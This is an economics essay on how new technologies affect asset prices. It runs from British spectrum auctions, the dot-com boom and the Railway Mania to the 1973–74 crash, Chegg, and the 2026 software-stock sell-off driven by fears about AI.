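Britain sold its 4G licences in 2013 for £2.34 billion, about a tenth of the 3G total. Comms Business' *UK learns lessons from 3G auction* reported that prices in other countries had suggested the sale would raise £3 billion to £4 billion, and concluded that the operators had learned not to overpay. City AM's *Another sort of Dutch auction from wary mobile firms* reported that the chancellor had been counting on £3.5 billion. The sale raised about £37 per person, compared with about £380 in 2000, even though there was much less doubt about demand. But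 only two of the seven bidders lost, so the winners may have been willing to pay much more than they did.

The yearly fees for the original 3G frequencies provide a later estimate of their value. In 2011 the communications regulator, Ofcom, made the licences indefinite, with fees due from 2022. Ofcom's *Annual licence fees for 2100 MHz spectrum* (2021) set the rate, and the bills listed by Wiggin, a law firm, total about £67 million a year for the four remaining operators. Ofcom had proposed treating a year's fee as 5.4 per cent of the value of a twenty-year licence, which implies that the frequencies were worth about £1.2 billion. The 2000 total is equivalent to about £45 billion after inflation, on Myers's figures. Even so, Frontier Economics' *Annual Licence Fee for 2100 MHz Spectrum*, which Vodafone submitted to Ofcom, argued that the fee should be about a third lower than Ofcom had proposed.

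This comparison doesn't measure what the licences earned in their first twenty years. By 2021 operators could use several other frequency bands, which made the 3G band less scarce and reduced its rent, just as Uber's cars reduced the rent from a taxi medallion. But a late start alone doesn't easily explain the low values in 2013 and 2021, because the customers had arrived by then. The low values suggest that the bidders in 2000 also overestimated how much of the profit from mobile data would go to the owners of the frequencies. That was an easy mistake to make because the previous generation of licences had been so profitable.

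## Why shares in a new technology can rise and fall while it succeeds

People who buy shares in a new technology, like the companies that bid for 3G licences in 2000, have to put a single figure on income that nobody can forecast well. If they are unsure how fast a company will grow, they may reasonably pay more for it than if they knew, and the price may later fall even though the technology works.

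### Uncertain growth

By the same formula as for the taxi licence, a company certain to grow by 5 per cent a year is worth 20 times its yearly income at a 10 per cent discount rate. If growth is equally likely to be 2 or 8 per cent, it still averages 5 per cent, but the company is worth 12.5 times its income at 2 per cent growth and 50 times at 8 per cent, so a buyer should pay the average, 31.25 times. The price is higher because three extra points of growth add far more value than three fewer points take away.

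When a company's future growth is uncertain, its share price can fall as investors learn more, even without bad news. If growth rates of 2, 5 and 8 per cent are equally likely, the company is worth 27.5 times its income. If growth then turns out to be 5 per cent, the average investors expected, the price falls by 27 per cent.

Uncertain growth also makes a price more sensitive to the discount rate. If the rate rises from 10 to 12 per cent, the company with certain growth loses 29 per cent of its value, while the one with equal chances of 2 and 8 per cent growth loses 44 per cent.

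Pástor and Veronesi (2004), in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, applied this reasoning to the dot-com boom. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index full of technology companies, rose from 1,114 in August 1996 to 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000, and was back at 1,114 by October 2002. Pástor and Veronesi argued that uncertainty about growth lowers the average growth needed to justify a high price, in reply to critics who said internet companies would have to grow implausibly fast to justify their peak prices. In their example, a share sells for 50 times its dividend and the discount rate is 20 per cent. That price requires dividend growth of 18 per cent a year forever if growth is certain, but an average of only about 13 per cent if growth is uncertain with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points.

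That example depends heavily on extreme success. The company's growth rate could be anywhere from about 6 per cent to just under 20 per cent, and two-thirds of the share's value comes from the top tenth of that range, where the company forever grows at almost the discount rate. The full model uses the more cautious assumption that competitors can arrive at any time and end a company's unusually high profits.

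Pástor and Veronesi used the full model to calculate how uncertain investors must have been to pay the prices of March 2000. That much uncertainty would also have made share prices swing about as widely as they did. Other evidence suggests that uncertainty was high: profits varied more from one technology company to another, share prices reacted more strongly to earnings announcements, and companies were joining the stock market earlier in their lives. Pástor and Veronesi say that the peak prices can be explained without assuming investors were irrational, but they do not claim that investors were rational, and the evidence does not prove it.

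### From a small trial to the whole economy

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) tries to explain why prices fall when a technology succeeds. In its model, a new technology appears in an economy that already has an older one. At first, the new technology is equally likely to raise or lower the yearly return on capital.

Investors dislike risk and cannot undo a switch to the new technology, so they let a few small companies try it first and learn from those companies' profits. In the standard version of the model, they decide after eight years whether the whole economy should adopt it. Switching uses up 10 per cent of the economy's capital, and the gain is still uncertain, so they adopt only if they expect the technology to add about 4 percentage points to a normal return of about 12 per cent a year.

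While the trial is small, a failure would cost investors little of their total wealth. Uncertainty therefore raises the trial companies' share prices, as in the earlier examples, and good profits push them higher still. But each success also makes the whole economy more likely to depend on the technology. If it then disappointed, investors would lose money on these shares just as the rest of their wealth was shrinking. They want a higher return for taking that risk, so the discount rate rises for all shares, and most of all for shares in the new technology. Prices rise at first because profits improve, then fall once the higher discount rate outweighs that improvement.

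For a trial company at the moment of decision, the model gives

price with adoption = price without adoption × e^(−γA²σ²)

Here γ measures how much investors dislike risk, σ is their remaining uncertainty about the yearly gain, and A is roughly the number of years over which the gain will build up. In the standard version, γ is 4, σ is about 3.5 percentage points and A is about 18. With these values, the company is worth about 80 per cent less if investors narrowly decide to adopt than if they narrowly decide not to. They may still adopt because they expect it to make them richer in the long run.

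Investors in the model cannot predict the peak. Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 possible histories, and only about 2 per cent ended in adoption. In those histories, the trial companies' shares typically rose and then fell relative to the companies' capital, with the fall lasting about five years. Across all 50,000, shares earned on average exactly the return that investors had required, so a trader who sold early in every history would have gained nothing. The rise and fall seem predictable only because historians choose to study technologies that succeeded, such as railways and the internet.

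### Evidence from the internet and American railways

The model predicts that shares in the new technology should become riskier as adoption approaches. Their beta should rise, meaning they should move more strongly with the rest of the market. The table gives Pástor and Veronesi's main results. For the internet, they compared Nasdaq shares with those on the New York and American stock exchanges, and for railways, they compared railway shares with others in New York. Volatility is the standard deviation of returns over a year.

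| Measure | Internet | American railways |
|---|---|---|
| Beta of the new technology's shares | 1.0 in 1997, 2.0 in mid-2002 | 0.2 in 1850, 1.8 in 1856 |
| Volatility of those shares | 11% in 1995, 47% in early 2002 | 33.5% in 1857 |
| Volatility of other shares | 8% in 1995, 21% in late 2002 | 23.1% in 1857 |
| Fall in the new technology's shares | 78%, March 2000 to October 2002 | 58%, June 1853 to October 1857 |
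| Fall in other shares | Much smaller | 34%, June 1853 to October 1857 |

On this reading, large-scale adoption came around 1857 for American railways and by 2002 for the internet. The railway date roughly fits the historical record. The network grew from 9,021 miles in 1850 to 30,626 in 1860, and the first railway bridge over the Mississippi opened in 1856. American productivity growth also picked up after 2002, from about 1 per cent a year to 2.5 per cent in 2004 and 2005.

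The railway evidence is limited because no month before 1848 has usable returns for more than five railway companies. A banking panic in 1857 contributed to the fall in prices, though shares had started falling well before it. The dates are also a weak test because Pástor and Veronesi infer when adoption happened partly from the share prices that adoption is supposed to explain. The rise in beta is better evidence because theories in which investors are simply too optimistic do not usually predict it.

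Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, found a more serious problem. In the standard version of the model, the economy can adopt the technology only on one fixed date. Shortly before that date, a little good news can change the forecast from no adoption to adoption on that date. Risk then jumps so much that prices fall. Pástor and Veronesi also solved a version in which investors can adopt at any time. They reported very similar results, but showed only the ratio of share prices to the companies' capital. Gutierrez and Ready reran that version with the original code and found that the prices themselves rise all the way to adoption. The ratio falls because the companies' capital grows even faster.

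When investors can choose the date of adoption, each piece of good news brings it a little closer. The discount rate rises gradually, and higher profits more than offset its effect on prices. Gutierrez and Ready could make prices fall only with model settings they consider implausible.

They also checked what happened to profits in the dot-com crash. If a rising discount rate caused the crash, profits should still have been improving when prices began to fall. But for the fifth of Nasdaq companies with the highest price-to-sales ratios, both actual and forecast profits dropped sharply along with the shares. This fits disappointed hopes better than a higher discount rate. It is also consistent with the argument about uncertain growth, which allows prices to fall when growth turns out to be slow.

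### Optimists and people who plan to sell to them

Other theories start from disagreement among investors. In 1977 the economist Edward Miller argued that if sceptics cannot easily sell a share short, optimists set its price. Suppose 100 investors' valuations of a share are spread evenly from $10 to $30, and only 25 shares are available, one per investor. The price will be about $25, although the average opinion is $20. If a new technology widens the range of opinions to between $0 and $40, the price rises to $30. If the company's founders then sell another 25 shares, the price falls to $20 without anyone changing their mind.

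In 2003, José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong added the prospect of resale. Suppose that two groups of investors both value a share at $20 today. Next year one group will value it at $30 and the other at $10, but nobody knows which. Whoever owns the share can then sell it to the optimists. Ignoring discounting, buyers will therefore pay up to $30 today, even though they all think the dividends are worth only $20. This requires each group to be overconfident, since both know that the other will disagree but neither revises its own valuation in response.

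Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson attributed high internet share prices partly to limits on short selling. Pástor and Veronesi object that Ofek and Richardson did not show the effect was large enough to explain prices as high as those of March 2000. Unlike the uncertain-growth theory, the short-selling theory does explain why a boom might end when companies and their founders sell more shares.

Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier showed in 2003 why well-informed traders may hold overpriced shares during such a boom instead of selling and ending it. In their model, traders discover at different times that a share is overpriced, and none of them knows how many others have noticed. No single trader can bring the price down. If the share is rising by 3 per cent a month and would halve in a crash, holding it for another month is worthwhile as long as the chance of a crash is below about 6 per cent.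 Each trader tries to sell shortly before the rest, and the boom lasts until enough of them sell at once.

Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel tested this idea in 2004 on hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment funds for wealthy clients and institutions. They found that the funds invested heavily in technology shares during the boom, which means they did not hold prices down. The funds also seem to have known the shares were overpriced. The proportion of their portfolios in technology peaked in September 1999, about six months before the Nasdaq did, and they often reduced their holdings of individual companies before those shares fell. Avoiding technology shares was also risky. Tiger Management, a large hedge fund that did so, lost many of its clients and announced its closure in March 2000, the month the Nasdaq peaked. Shleifer and Vishny had described the same pressure from clients.

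### Britain's Railway Mania

British railways in the 1840s are a good test of these theories, because the technology spread rapidly while investors lost heavily. Private companies built the lines, but each line needed an Act of Parliament to force landowners to sell. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) reports that Parliament authorised 91 miles of new railway in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Construction took years, so spending peaked only in 1847, at about £44 million, compared with a national government budget of about £50 million.

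Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, built a share index of the companies that were already running trains when the boom began. It rose from 1,000 in January 1843 to 1,717 on 8 August 1845, then fell to 734 by the end of 1850. Another index that Odlyzko cites fell 64 per cent between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Dividends kept growing for almost two years after share prices peaked. They rose from 4.4 per cent of shareholders' paid-in capital to 7.3 per cent in July 1847, then dropped to 2.9 per cent by the end of 1850. Including dividends, investors in the railways in Campbell's index earned about 7 per cent in total over the eight years, compared with 57 per cent for investors in other large companies.

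Over the same period, the length of track in use grew from 2,057 miles to 6,123. Railway revenue rose from £6 million in 1845 to £15 million in 1852, a success by most standards. But Odlyzko calculates that investors were implicitly counting on about £60 million by the early 1850s, which would have been more than a tenth of national income and about equal to all the tax paid in the country.

Odlyzko argues that investors could have known this was unrealistic. In the 1830s, railway promoters forecast revenue by counting existing traffic on roads and canals, and their forecasts were remarkably accurate. Anyone who looked carefully at that method in 1845 would have seen that the new lines could not pay. The information was public and the calculations needed only ordinary arithmetic. Odlyzko therefore considers the mania a clear case of an inefficient market, in which investors shared a "collective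 hallucination". One weakness of this argument is that Odlyzko himself inferred the £60 million from the network and profits that investors hoped for.

Campbell reached a milder conclusion by comparing railways with 22 other large companies in each of 417 weeks. Based on current dividends alone, railway shares looked too expensive in 80 of those weeks. When Campbell included dividend growth over the following two years, they were never overpriced, but with six years of growth included, they looked too expensive in 41 weeks. Campbell concludes that investors were short-sighted but rational, because they priced railways consistently with other shares and forecast the next two years well, but failed to see further.

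A good two-year forecast does little to justify a share price, because at a discount rate of 5 per cent, the first two years provide only about 10 per cent of the present value of a flat income. Campbell and Odlyzko agree that investors missed the later fall in dividends, but differ on whether investors could have foreseen it.

Campbell points out that some of the causes were hard to predict. The first newspaper reports of potato blight appeared in September 1845, a month after the peak, and a financial crisis followed in 1847. Companies had also manipulated their accounts. But investors could follow the expansion of the network, because Parliament approved every line in public. By the end of the 1846 session it had authorised about 8,000 miles in three years, more than three times the length of track in use in 1845. Campbell's index fell 18 per cent in the autumn of 1845, but it held steady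 throughout 1846 and began its long decline only in January 1847. Prices therefore seem to have lagged public information about overbuilding, even if some investors expected that many of the authorised lines would never open.

Still, "hallucination" is probably too strong a word. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes an earlier railway mania in the 1830s that looked just as wild but turned out to be profitable, so investors in 1845 had recently seen the sceptics proved wrong. They were also right about railways in the long run. Revenue reached £109 million in 1905, and the network peaked at about 24,000 miles in the early 1920s, close to the size enthusiasts had expected by 1851.

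The other theories fit the evidence less well. Campbell and Turner (2010), in *The Greatest Bubble in History*, tested whether a rising discount rate, as in Pástor and Veronesi's model, caused the fall in prices, and found little evidence that it did. A theory in which informed traders profit from novices also fits poorly. Campbell and Turner, in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, searched records of the investors and found very few who seemed naive. Railway insiders invested large sums of their own money and did no better than other experienced investors.

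### Competition and the customers' gain

Competition offers a simpler explanation for the fall in railway dividends. Suppose a line costs £1 million to build and earns £100,000 a year. If investors want a return of 5 per cent, the line is worth £2 million, so another company has a reason to build a second line beside it for £1 million. The second line attracts new passengers, but the two companies cut fares to compete, and each ends up earning £50,000 a year. Each line is then worth £1 million. More people travel and they pay less, but the first company's shares have lost half their value.

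Similarly, the receipts of the ten largest British railways rose by 44 per cent between 1847 and 1850, but the length of their lines rose by 110 per cent, so receipts per mile fell by almost a third. Campbell and Turner, in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?*, argue that the managers were not foolish to expand. A company that refused to build a new route risked losing the traffic to a rival, so each company protected its own position by building, even though all of them would have earned more if they had all built less.

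Pástor and Veronesi accept that new technology tends to benefit workers and consumers in the long run, and that higher productivity raises profits only for a while. People often defend the mania by pointing to the gains to customers, arguing that some investors lost their money but Britain got its railways. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, put this argument to Odlyzko and two historians of bubbles, William Quinn and John Turner, and all three were less optimistic. One reason for doubt is that companies competing for territory often duplicated each other's lines.

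### Technologies without a boom

Railways and the internet are famous partly because of their crashes. In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch compared 88 technologies from the past 150 years or so, including some that set off speculative booms, such as radio and aviation in the 1920s, and many that did not. They conclude that an important invention can spread without a bubble, and that four conditions make a bubble more likely.

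The first condition is uncertainty about how anyone will make money from the technology. In the early days of radio, for example, it was unclear who would pay for the programmes. A boom is also more likely if investors can buy shares in companies that do little besides work on the technology. Someone who admired nylon in 1938 could only buy shares in DuPont, which sold many other chemicals. The remaining conditions are a supply of inexperienced investors and a good story, such as Charles Lindbergh's solo flight across the Atlantic in 1927, which drew the public into aviation shares.

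Because Goldfarb and Kirsch included technologies without a boom, their survey avoids some of the selection effect. But whether a technology makes a good story is subjective, and hard to judge fairly when the outcome is known. Their condition about inexperienced investors also fits the Railway Mania badly, if Campbell and Turner are right that few inexperienced investors took part.

### AI shares in late 2026

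American shares were expensive in 2026 by some measures. *The AI boom* (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026), an August post on the European Central Bank's blog, showed that share prices were close to a historical peak relative to average inflation-adjusted profits over the previous ten years. Shares in Nvidia, which designs chips for AI, had risen 20-fold since 2022.

Prices looked less extreme relative to expected profits. CEIBS's *AI Bubble*, from a business school in Shanghai, reports that in autumn 2026 the S&P 500 traded at 19 times the profits analysts expected over the next year. The two measures differ because profits have grown quickly and analysts expect them to grow further. Both measures cover the whole index, so they are only a rough guide to the companies that supply AI. But they suggest that high prices now depend on whether those profit forecasts come true.

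If investors are paying for uncertain growth, AI shares could be expensive without being overpriced. Prices should then fall relative to profits as it becomes clearer what AI will earn. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* describes this as the simplest lesson of Pástor and Veronesi's work. Share prices can still rise while this happens. If a company's shares go from 40 times its profits to 25 times while its profits double, the share price rises by a quarter.

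Andersson and colleagues are more pessimistic. They think share prices are likely to fall whether or not today's prices are rational, partly because investors will want a higher return once the whole economy depends on AI. This goes further than the model they cite, by Pástor and Veronesi, in which investors never expect prices to fall, since a fall that everyone could foresee would already have happened. Gutierrez and Ready find no sign so far that a rise in the discount rate, the return investors require, is pushing prices down. They cite a survey in which about 70 per cent of firms were already using AI, so any such rise should be well under way, but AI companies' profits and share prices both rose from October 2022 to December 2025. If AI shares do crash, Gutierrez and Ready think a higher discount rate is unlikely to be the reason.

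Miller's theory applies better to some AI companies than to others. Sceptics can easily sell Nvidia short, because its shares trade in huge numbers. They would find it harder to bet against a newly listed company whose founders still hold most of the shares, and its share price could drop when the founders sell.

Owen Lamont, a fund manager and former finance professor, also looks at share sales. In January 2026, as the S&P 500 passed 7,000 for the first time, he told Fortune (2026) that AI shares were not yet in a bubble because the "smart money" had not started to leave. Share sales are a sensible sign to watch, since Greenwood and colleagues found that heavy issuance of new shares often came before low returns. They are a weaker guide to whether prices are already too high. Hedge funds were still buying technology shares in 1999, so informed investors may hold AI shares today because they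 expect to sell them at a higher price.

Competition could lower AI share prices even if the forecasts for the technology are right. Nvidia's high profits from AI chips give other companies a reason to design their own, just as high railway dividends encouraged rival lines. If these companies succeed, AI will become cheaper to run and more people will use it, but Nvidia's shareholders will keep less of the gain.

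## Shares marked down before the threatened income falls

Established companies can lose much of their share price to a new technology before they lose any customers to it. Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001), in *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, argue that this happened to the whole American stock market because investors realised computers would displace the companies then listed. The market was worth more than a year's national output in 1972 but only 45 per cent of a year's output by 1974, and it stayed near that level for a decade.

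### The crash of 1973–74

In Hobijn and Jovanovic's model, new capital destroys old capital after a delay. Existing companies have equipment and habits that suit the old technology, and their managers resist the new one. The companies that will eventually introduce it are still private or do not exist yet, so investors cannot buy their shares on the stock market. When investors learn what is coming, the old companies' shares fall at once, and no listed winners rise to offset the loss. The whole market therefore falls on good news about technology and recovers years later, when the new companies list their shares. An earlier version of the paper adds that takeovers could have removed resistant managers sooner, but rarely did so before the mid-1980s.

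Hobijn and Jovanovic found that shares fell furthest in the industries that later invested most in computers, which supports the argument. Much of the market's later rise came from companies that joined it after 1972, such as Microsoft, which listed in 1986. By 2000 the market was worth more than twice national output, though this was partly due to the dot-com boom.

The obvious rival explanation is oil. Arab producers began an embargo in October 1973, and the oil price roughly quadrupled within months. Hobijn and Jovanovic reply that shares in energy-intensive industries did not fall unusually far. But the timing supports the oil explanation, because the S&P 500 was still within about 10 per cent of its January 1973 peak when the embargo began, and most of the fall came afterwards. In 2010 Sami Alpanda and Adrian Peralta-Alva argued that expensive oil had made energy-intensive machinery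 obsolete. Their model produces a 24 per cent fall in company values, nearly half the actual decline.

The size of the fall is another difficulty. Suppose the discount rate minus growth was 5 per cent, and investors in 1973 expected the new companies to arrive twelve years later. A fall of 55 per cent, which is about how far the market fell, would then have been justified only if the newcomers went on to take all of the old companies' income. At 3 per cent, they would still have had to take about four-fifths of it. Yet Exxon, Coca-Cola and Procter & Gamble were all making large profits in 2000.

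Hobijn and Jovanovic also have to assume that investors understood the microprocessor's importance by early 1973, although the first one went on sale only in November 1971. The industry pattern is indirect evidence that some did. Computers may well have deepened the fall, but they probably did not cause most of it.

### Companies that employ people to do what AI can do

The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 allows a better test, because the news has a date and researchers can sort companies by how much it should affect them. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, sorted them by the work their employees do. They used a language model to judge whether generative AI could greatly speed up each task in each occupation. Of 19,265 tasks, 14 per cent were directly exposed, according to a summary of the research by the asset manager Mirova, also titled *Generative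 AI and Firm Values*. A company's exposure depends on its mix of occupations, so a firm that employs mostly programmers scores higher than one that employs mostly roofers.

Eisfeldt and colleagues then formed a portfolio that bought shares in the most exposed companies and shorted those in the least exposed. It earned 5 per cent in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. They put the return at 0.44 per cent a day in a 2024 version of their paper. The gap in returns between the most and least exposed companies was wider among those that owned a lot of data.

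The exposed companies gained because investors expected them to replace costly labour with cheap software. The threatened income was workers' future wages, which are not traded as shares. Later events fit this interpretation. Dessaint (2025), in *Discussion of “Generative AI and Firm Values”*, lists the main findings: exposed companies went on to earn higher profits and advertise fewer jobs, and analysts raised their profit forecasts but not their sales forecasts.

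Two weeks of returns around a single event are still weak evidence. On the day ChatGPT appeared, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve signalled slower increases in interest rates, and the S&P 500 rose by about 3 per cent. Shares in companies with many programmers may have responded more strongly to that news. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reduces this concern because it covers 29 releases of major AI models. Shares that are more sensitive to AI did better than less sensitive ones in the days around those releases, and helpful interest-rate news is unlikely to have arrived each time.

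### Chegg

Chegg, an American company, sold students subscriptions to homework help, a product that competes with AI. The table gives its yearly revenue, from its annual reports, and its year-end share price.

| Year | Revenue | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $644 million | $90 |
| 2021 | $776 million | $31 |
| 2022 | $767 million | $25 |
| 2023 | $716 million | $11 |
| 2024 | $618 million | $1.61 |

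On 1 May 2023 Chegg's chief executive told investors that ChatGPT was hurting the company's ability to attract new customers. The next day the shares fell by 48 per cent, from $17.60 to $9.08. Revenue fell by only 7 per cent that year and 14 per cent the next, but in the third quarter of 2025 it was 43 per cent lower than a year earlier.

The price therefore fell well before most of the revenue did, but with hindsight the one-day fall was too small. Anyone who bought at $9.08 had lost more than 80 per cent by the end of 2024. ChatGPT had nothing to do with most of the earlier decline. The shares had peaked above $110 in February 2021, when students were learning from home, and nearly halved in a single day that November after the company reported weaker demand.

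The selection effect applies to Chegg too, which is famous because it collapsed. Shares in Pearson, a British education publisher, fell about 15 per cent on the same day in May 2023, but by the end of 2024 they were well above their price before the fall. Investors marked down both companies on the same news, before they could have known which one would lose its customers.

### The software sell-off of early 2026

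In 2026 investors faced the same problem with a whole industry. Most large business-software companies rent out their programs over the internet (software as a service, or SaaS). Customers often pay a yearly fee for each employee who uses the program. AI threatens this income because customers might use it to write their own programs, or might need fewer paid users if AI agents do the employees' work.

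Software shares were already falling when the year began. RecentlyHeard's *Software Stocks Enter Bear Market On AI Disruption Fear* reported on 29 January that the iShares Expanded Tech-Software fund, which holds shares in many American software companies, was about 21 per cent below its recent high. Microsoft's shares were down about 10 per cent after it announced slower cloud growth. ServiceNow, which sells office workflow software, fell 11 per cent even though its growth had met expectations.

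The next day Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, released plug-ins for Cowork, a tool that lets Claude do office work. Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins* lists eleven, for jobs such as sales, finance, marketing and customer support. One, for legal work, could review documents and flag risks. The plug-ins were free to copy and edit, but only paying Claude users could run them in Cowork, in an early preview.

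On Tuesday 3 February investors sold shares, starting with companies that had legal and data businesses, including Thomson Reuters, RELX and LegalZoom. The software fund fell by 4.6 per cent, its sixth daily fall in a row, after losing 15 per cent in January. *Wall Street is convinced AI will kill SaaS* (Kahn, 2026), an article in Fortune, says that technology shares lost $285 billion within 24 hours of the release. The original Bloomberg report, *Anthropic AI tool sparks selloff from software to broader market* (Reinicke, Easton and Ren), gives that figure for software, financial services and asset management combined, so software companies lost less.

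The plug-ins cannot explain the earlier falls, and they contained little new technology. Start-ups had been selling AI tools to lawyers for more than two years, and investors had valued one of them, Harvey, at $5 billion the previous June. But the maker of a leading model had now begun to compete directly with the software companies. *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI’s path* (Ford and Reinicke, 2026) quotes an analyst who reasoned that if Anthropic was selling legal tools, it might move into sales, marketing or finance next.

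The S&P 500 software and services index lost about $1 trillion in the eight days to 5 February, according to Singh and Ahmed of Reuters. Over three months it had trailed the S&P 500 by nearly 24 percentage points, one of the widest gaps in thirty years (Reuters, *US software stocks tumble sparks concerns that AI trade is reshaping markets*, 2026). Commentators began to call the sell-off the "SaaSpocalypse".

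### The recovery and the December results

The index reached its low in April, more than 26 per cent below its late-January level. By then the software fund was down 30 per cent for the year. It then rose by about 15 per cent in a week, its best since 2001, according to *Software Stocks Log Their Strongest Week in Years as 2026 Slide Persists* (Particle.news, 2026). Carew (2026) reported in *Software stocks bounce back* that by 2 June it had gained nearly 42 per cent from the low and was down less than 2 per cent for the year.

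Company results helped software shares recover. White reported that shares in Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, rose by 22 per cent in a week in August after the company beat profit forecasts. On 6 October the S&P software index reached its highest level since November 2025. Analysts then expected the sector's profits to grow by 20.6 per cent in 2026, up from a forecast of 13.8 per cent at the end of March, according to *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade* (Sunil, 2026).

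The fear returned on 17 November, after OpenAI released two new models. Salesforce fell by more than 9 per cent that day and the software fund by more than 3. The German market report *Software-Aktien im freien Fall* also mentions as a possible cause that funds were selling software shares to raise money for Anthropic's stock market listing.

By late November the S&P software index was slightly down for the year, but returns varied widely among its members. In *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a Financial Times article published in Arabic, Herbert (2026) reports that the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had gained 72 and 89 per cent. Salesforce and Adobe had each lost more than 30 per cent, and Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, had lost 58 per cent. Investors had also turned against chipmakers, whose index was down for the year after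 a steep rise.

Salesforce announced its results for August to October on 2 December. Revenue was a record $11.6 billion, 13 per cent more than a year earlier, while net income fell 2.5 per cent to $2.03 billion, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). The shares had closed at $192.37, down 27 per cent for the year. AskTraders' *Salesforce Beats Q3 Estimates but Stock Plunges After Hours* reported that they fell another 9.6 per cent that evening because the company's forecast for the next quarter was lower than analysts had expected.

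### How unchanged earnings can go with a 30 per cent fall

When software shares crashed in February, Ford and Reinicke noted that neither Salesforce nor ServiceNow had missed its profit forecasts or told investors that it was losing customers to AI. The asset manager Robeco added in *Software rethought* (2026) that most software companies were still reporting profits above analysts' estimates. Both observations are correct, but they are weak evidence that the fall was a mistake.

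Suppose a software company earns $100 million a year and its discount rate minus its growth rate is 5 per cent. With no threat, it is worth $2 billion. Investors then come to believe that there is a 5 per cent chance each year that AI will permanently cut its income by 60 per cent. By the formula for a partial loss, the company is now worth $1.4 billion, or 30 per cent less. This year's profit has not changed, and the average forecast for next year's profit is only 3 per cent lower. Nobody could tell from the next few quarterly results whether the investors were right.

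A smaller disappointment about growth has the same effect. If the discount rate is 10 per cent and investors cut their forecast of yearly growth from 5 to 2.9 per cent, the price falls by about 30 per cent.

Many critics of the sell-off said that companies replace software slowly. James Cortada, a historian of information technology, told Kahn that businesses took most of a decade to move from their own servers to the cloud. He thinks customers will mostly use AI features from their existing suppliers, because replacing a payroll system is too risky. But a loss of income that is years away can still justify a large fall in share prices now. If everyone knew that the company in the example would keep all its income for ten years and then lose 60 per cent of it, its share price should fall by 36 per cent today.

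Shareholders can also lose when demand holds up. Kahn reports that the number of American print shops rose to a record 62,000 in 1995 because desktop publishing, which was supposed to kill commercial printers in the 1980s, had made it easier to open a shop. The extra competition squeezed profit margins and forced many shops to merge. If AI makes software cheap to write, there could be more software companies than ever and less profit for each.

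The speed of the recovery is better evidence that investors had gone too far. In the example, the price must rise 43 per cent to return from $1,400 million to $2,000 million, which is close to what the software fund gained between April and early June. If investors had only halved their estimate of the chance of disruption, to 2.5 per cent a year, the price would have risen 14 per cent. Higher profit forecasts explain little of the difference, because raising expected growth for 2026 from 13.8 to 20.6 per cent raises expected profit by only 6 per cent, and part of that change in forecasts came after June.

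The news in those two months was hardly enough to remove the threat. Carew mentions strong results from two database companies, Snowflake and MongoDB, and a speech in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AI agents would use more software tools than people do. Huang has a commercial interest in that forecast, since Nvidia sells the chips that run those agents. So it is hard to believe that the April and June prices were both good estimates of the same distant income. The recovery does not show which was closer, and the April price will look about right if AI takes most of the industry's profit in 2030.

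### Selling before anyone can name the losers

Some investors sold without trying to distinguish between companies. JPMorgan's analysts wrote in February that the market was "selling indiscriminately", according to The Daily Upside's *Wall Street’s AI Anxiety-Induced Software Selloff Gets a Reality Check*. A fund manager described a "sell-everything mindset" to Singh and Ahmed.

Marking shares down before income falls can be sensible, as it was for the 100 licences that each had a one-in-five chance of becoming worthless. Suppose ten software shares sell for $100 each, and investors learn that AI will make three of them worthless, but not which three. Each share should then sell for $70 until investors can identify the three, when the other seven should return to $100.

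In this example, the average price stays at $70 because sorting the companies does not change the total damage. But the real index recovered nearly all of its losses. The gap between Palo Alto and Intuit suggests that investors did learn more about individual companies, but they must also have become more optimistic about the industry as a whole, or willing to pay more for its profits.

Investors could probably have identified some of the safer companies in February. Goldman Sachs published a list of shares it expected to recover from the sell-off, including CrowdStrike, Palo Alto, Microsoft and Oracle, and another of shares it expected to lag, including Salesforce and Accenture. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto later rose steeply, Microsoft recovered, and Salesforce did not regain its losses. This suggests that prices in February did not reflect some public information about which companies were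 safer. The evidence is limited, because Accenture later reported strong profits and the security companies benefited from growing alarm about AI-assisted hacking, which investors may not have foreseen.

Investors were somewhat selective in what they sold. The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) found that, early in the year, shares in 64 per cent of software companies were down, but shares in companies with revenue growth above 20 per cent had risen. He also found that growth predicted returns better than profit margins or company size did. Some falls outside software also had a clear reason. Shares in the investment firms Ares, KKR and TPG dropped by more than 10 per cent at one point on 3 February because the firms had bought software companies or lent to them.

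A small event study in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examined share trading around one AI announcement on 24 February. Trading was unusually heavy, but the shares of eight older technology suppliers barely moved on average. Shares in sixteen financial companies that depend on old systems did worse. By then investors may already have marked down the suppliers and started to worry about their customers. With so few companies and a single date, the difference could easily have another cause.

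### Valuations that were high to begin with

In July 2025 software shares sold for nearly 40 times the profits analysts expected over the next year. By April 2026 the ratio was about 21, according to Particle.news. Prices fell by less than the ratio did. Dubach reports in *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* that the software fund was 32 per cent below its September peak at its low in early February, and Robeco put the ratio that month at 22. Profit forecasts must therefore have risen while prices fell.

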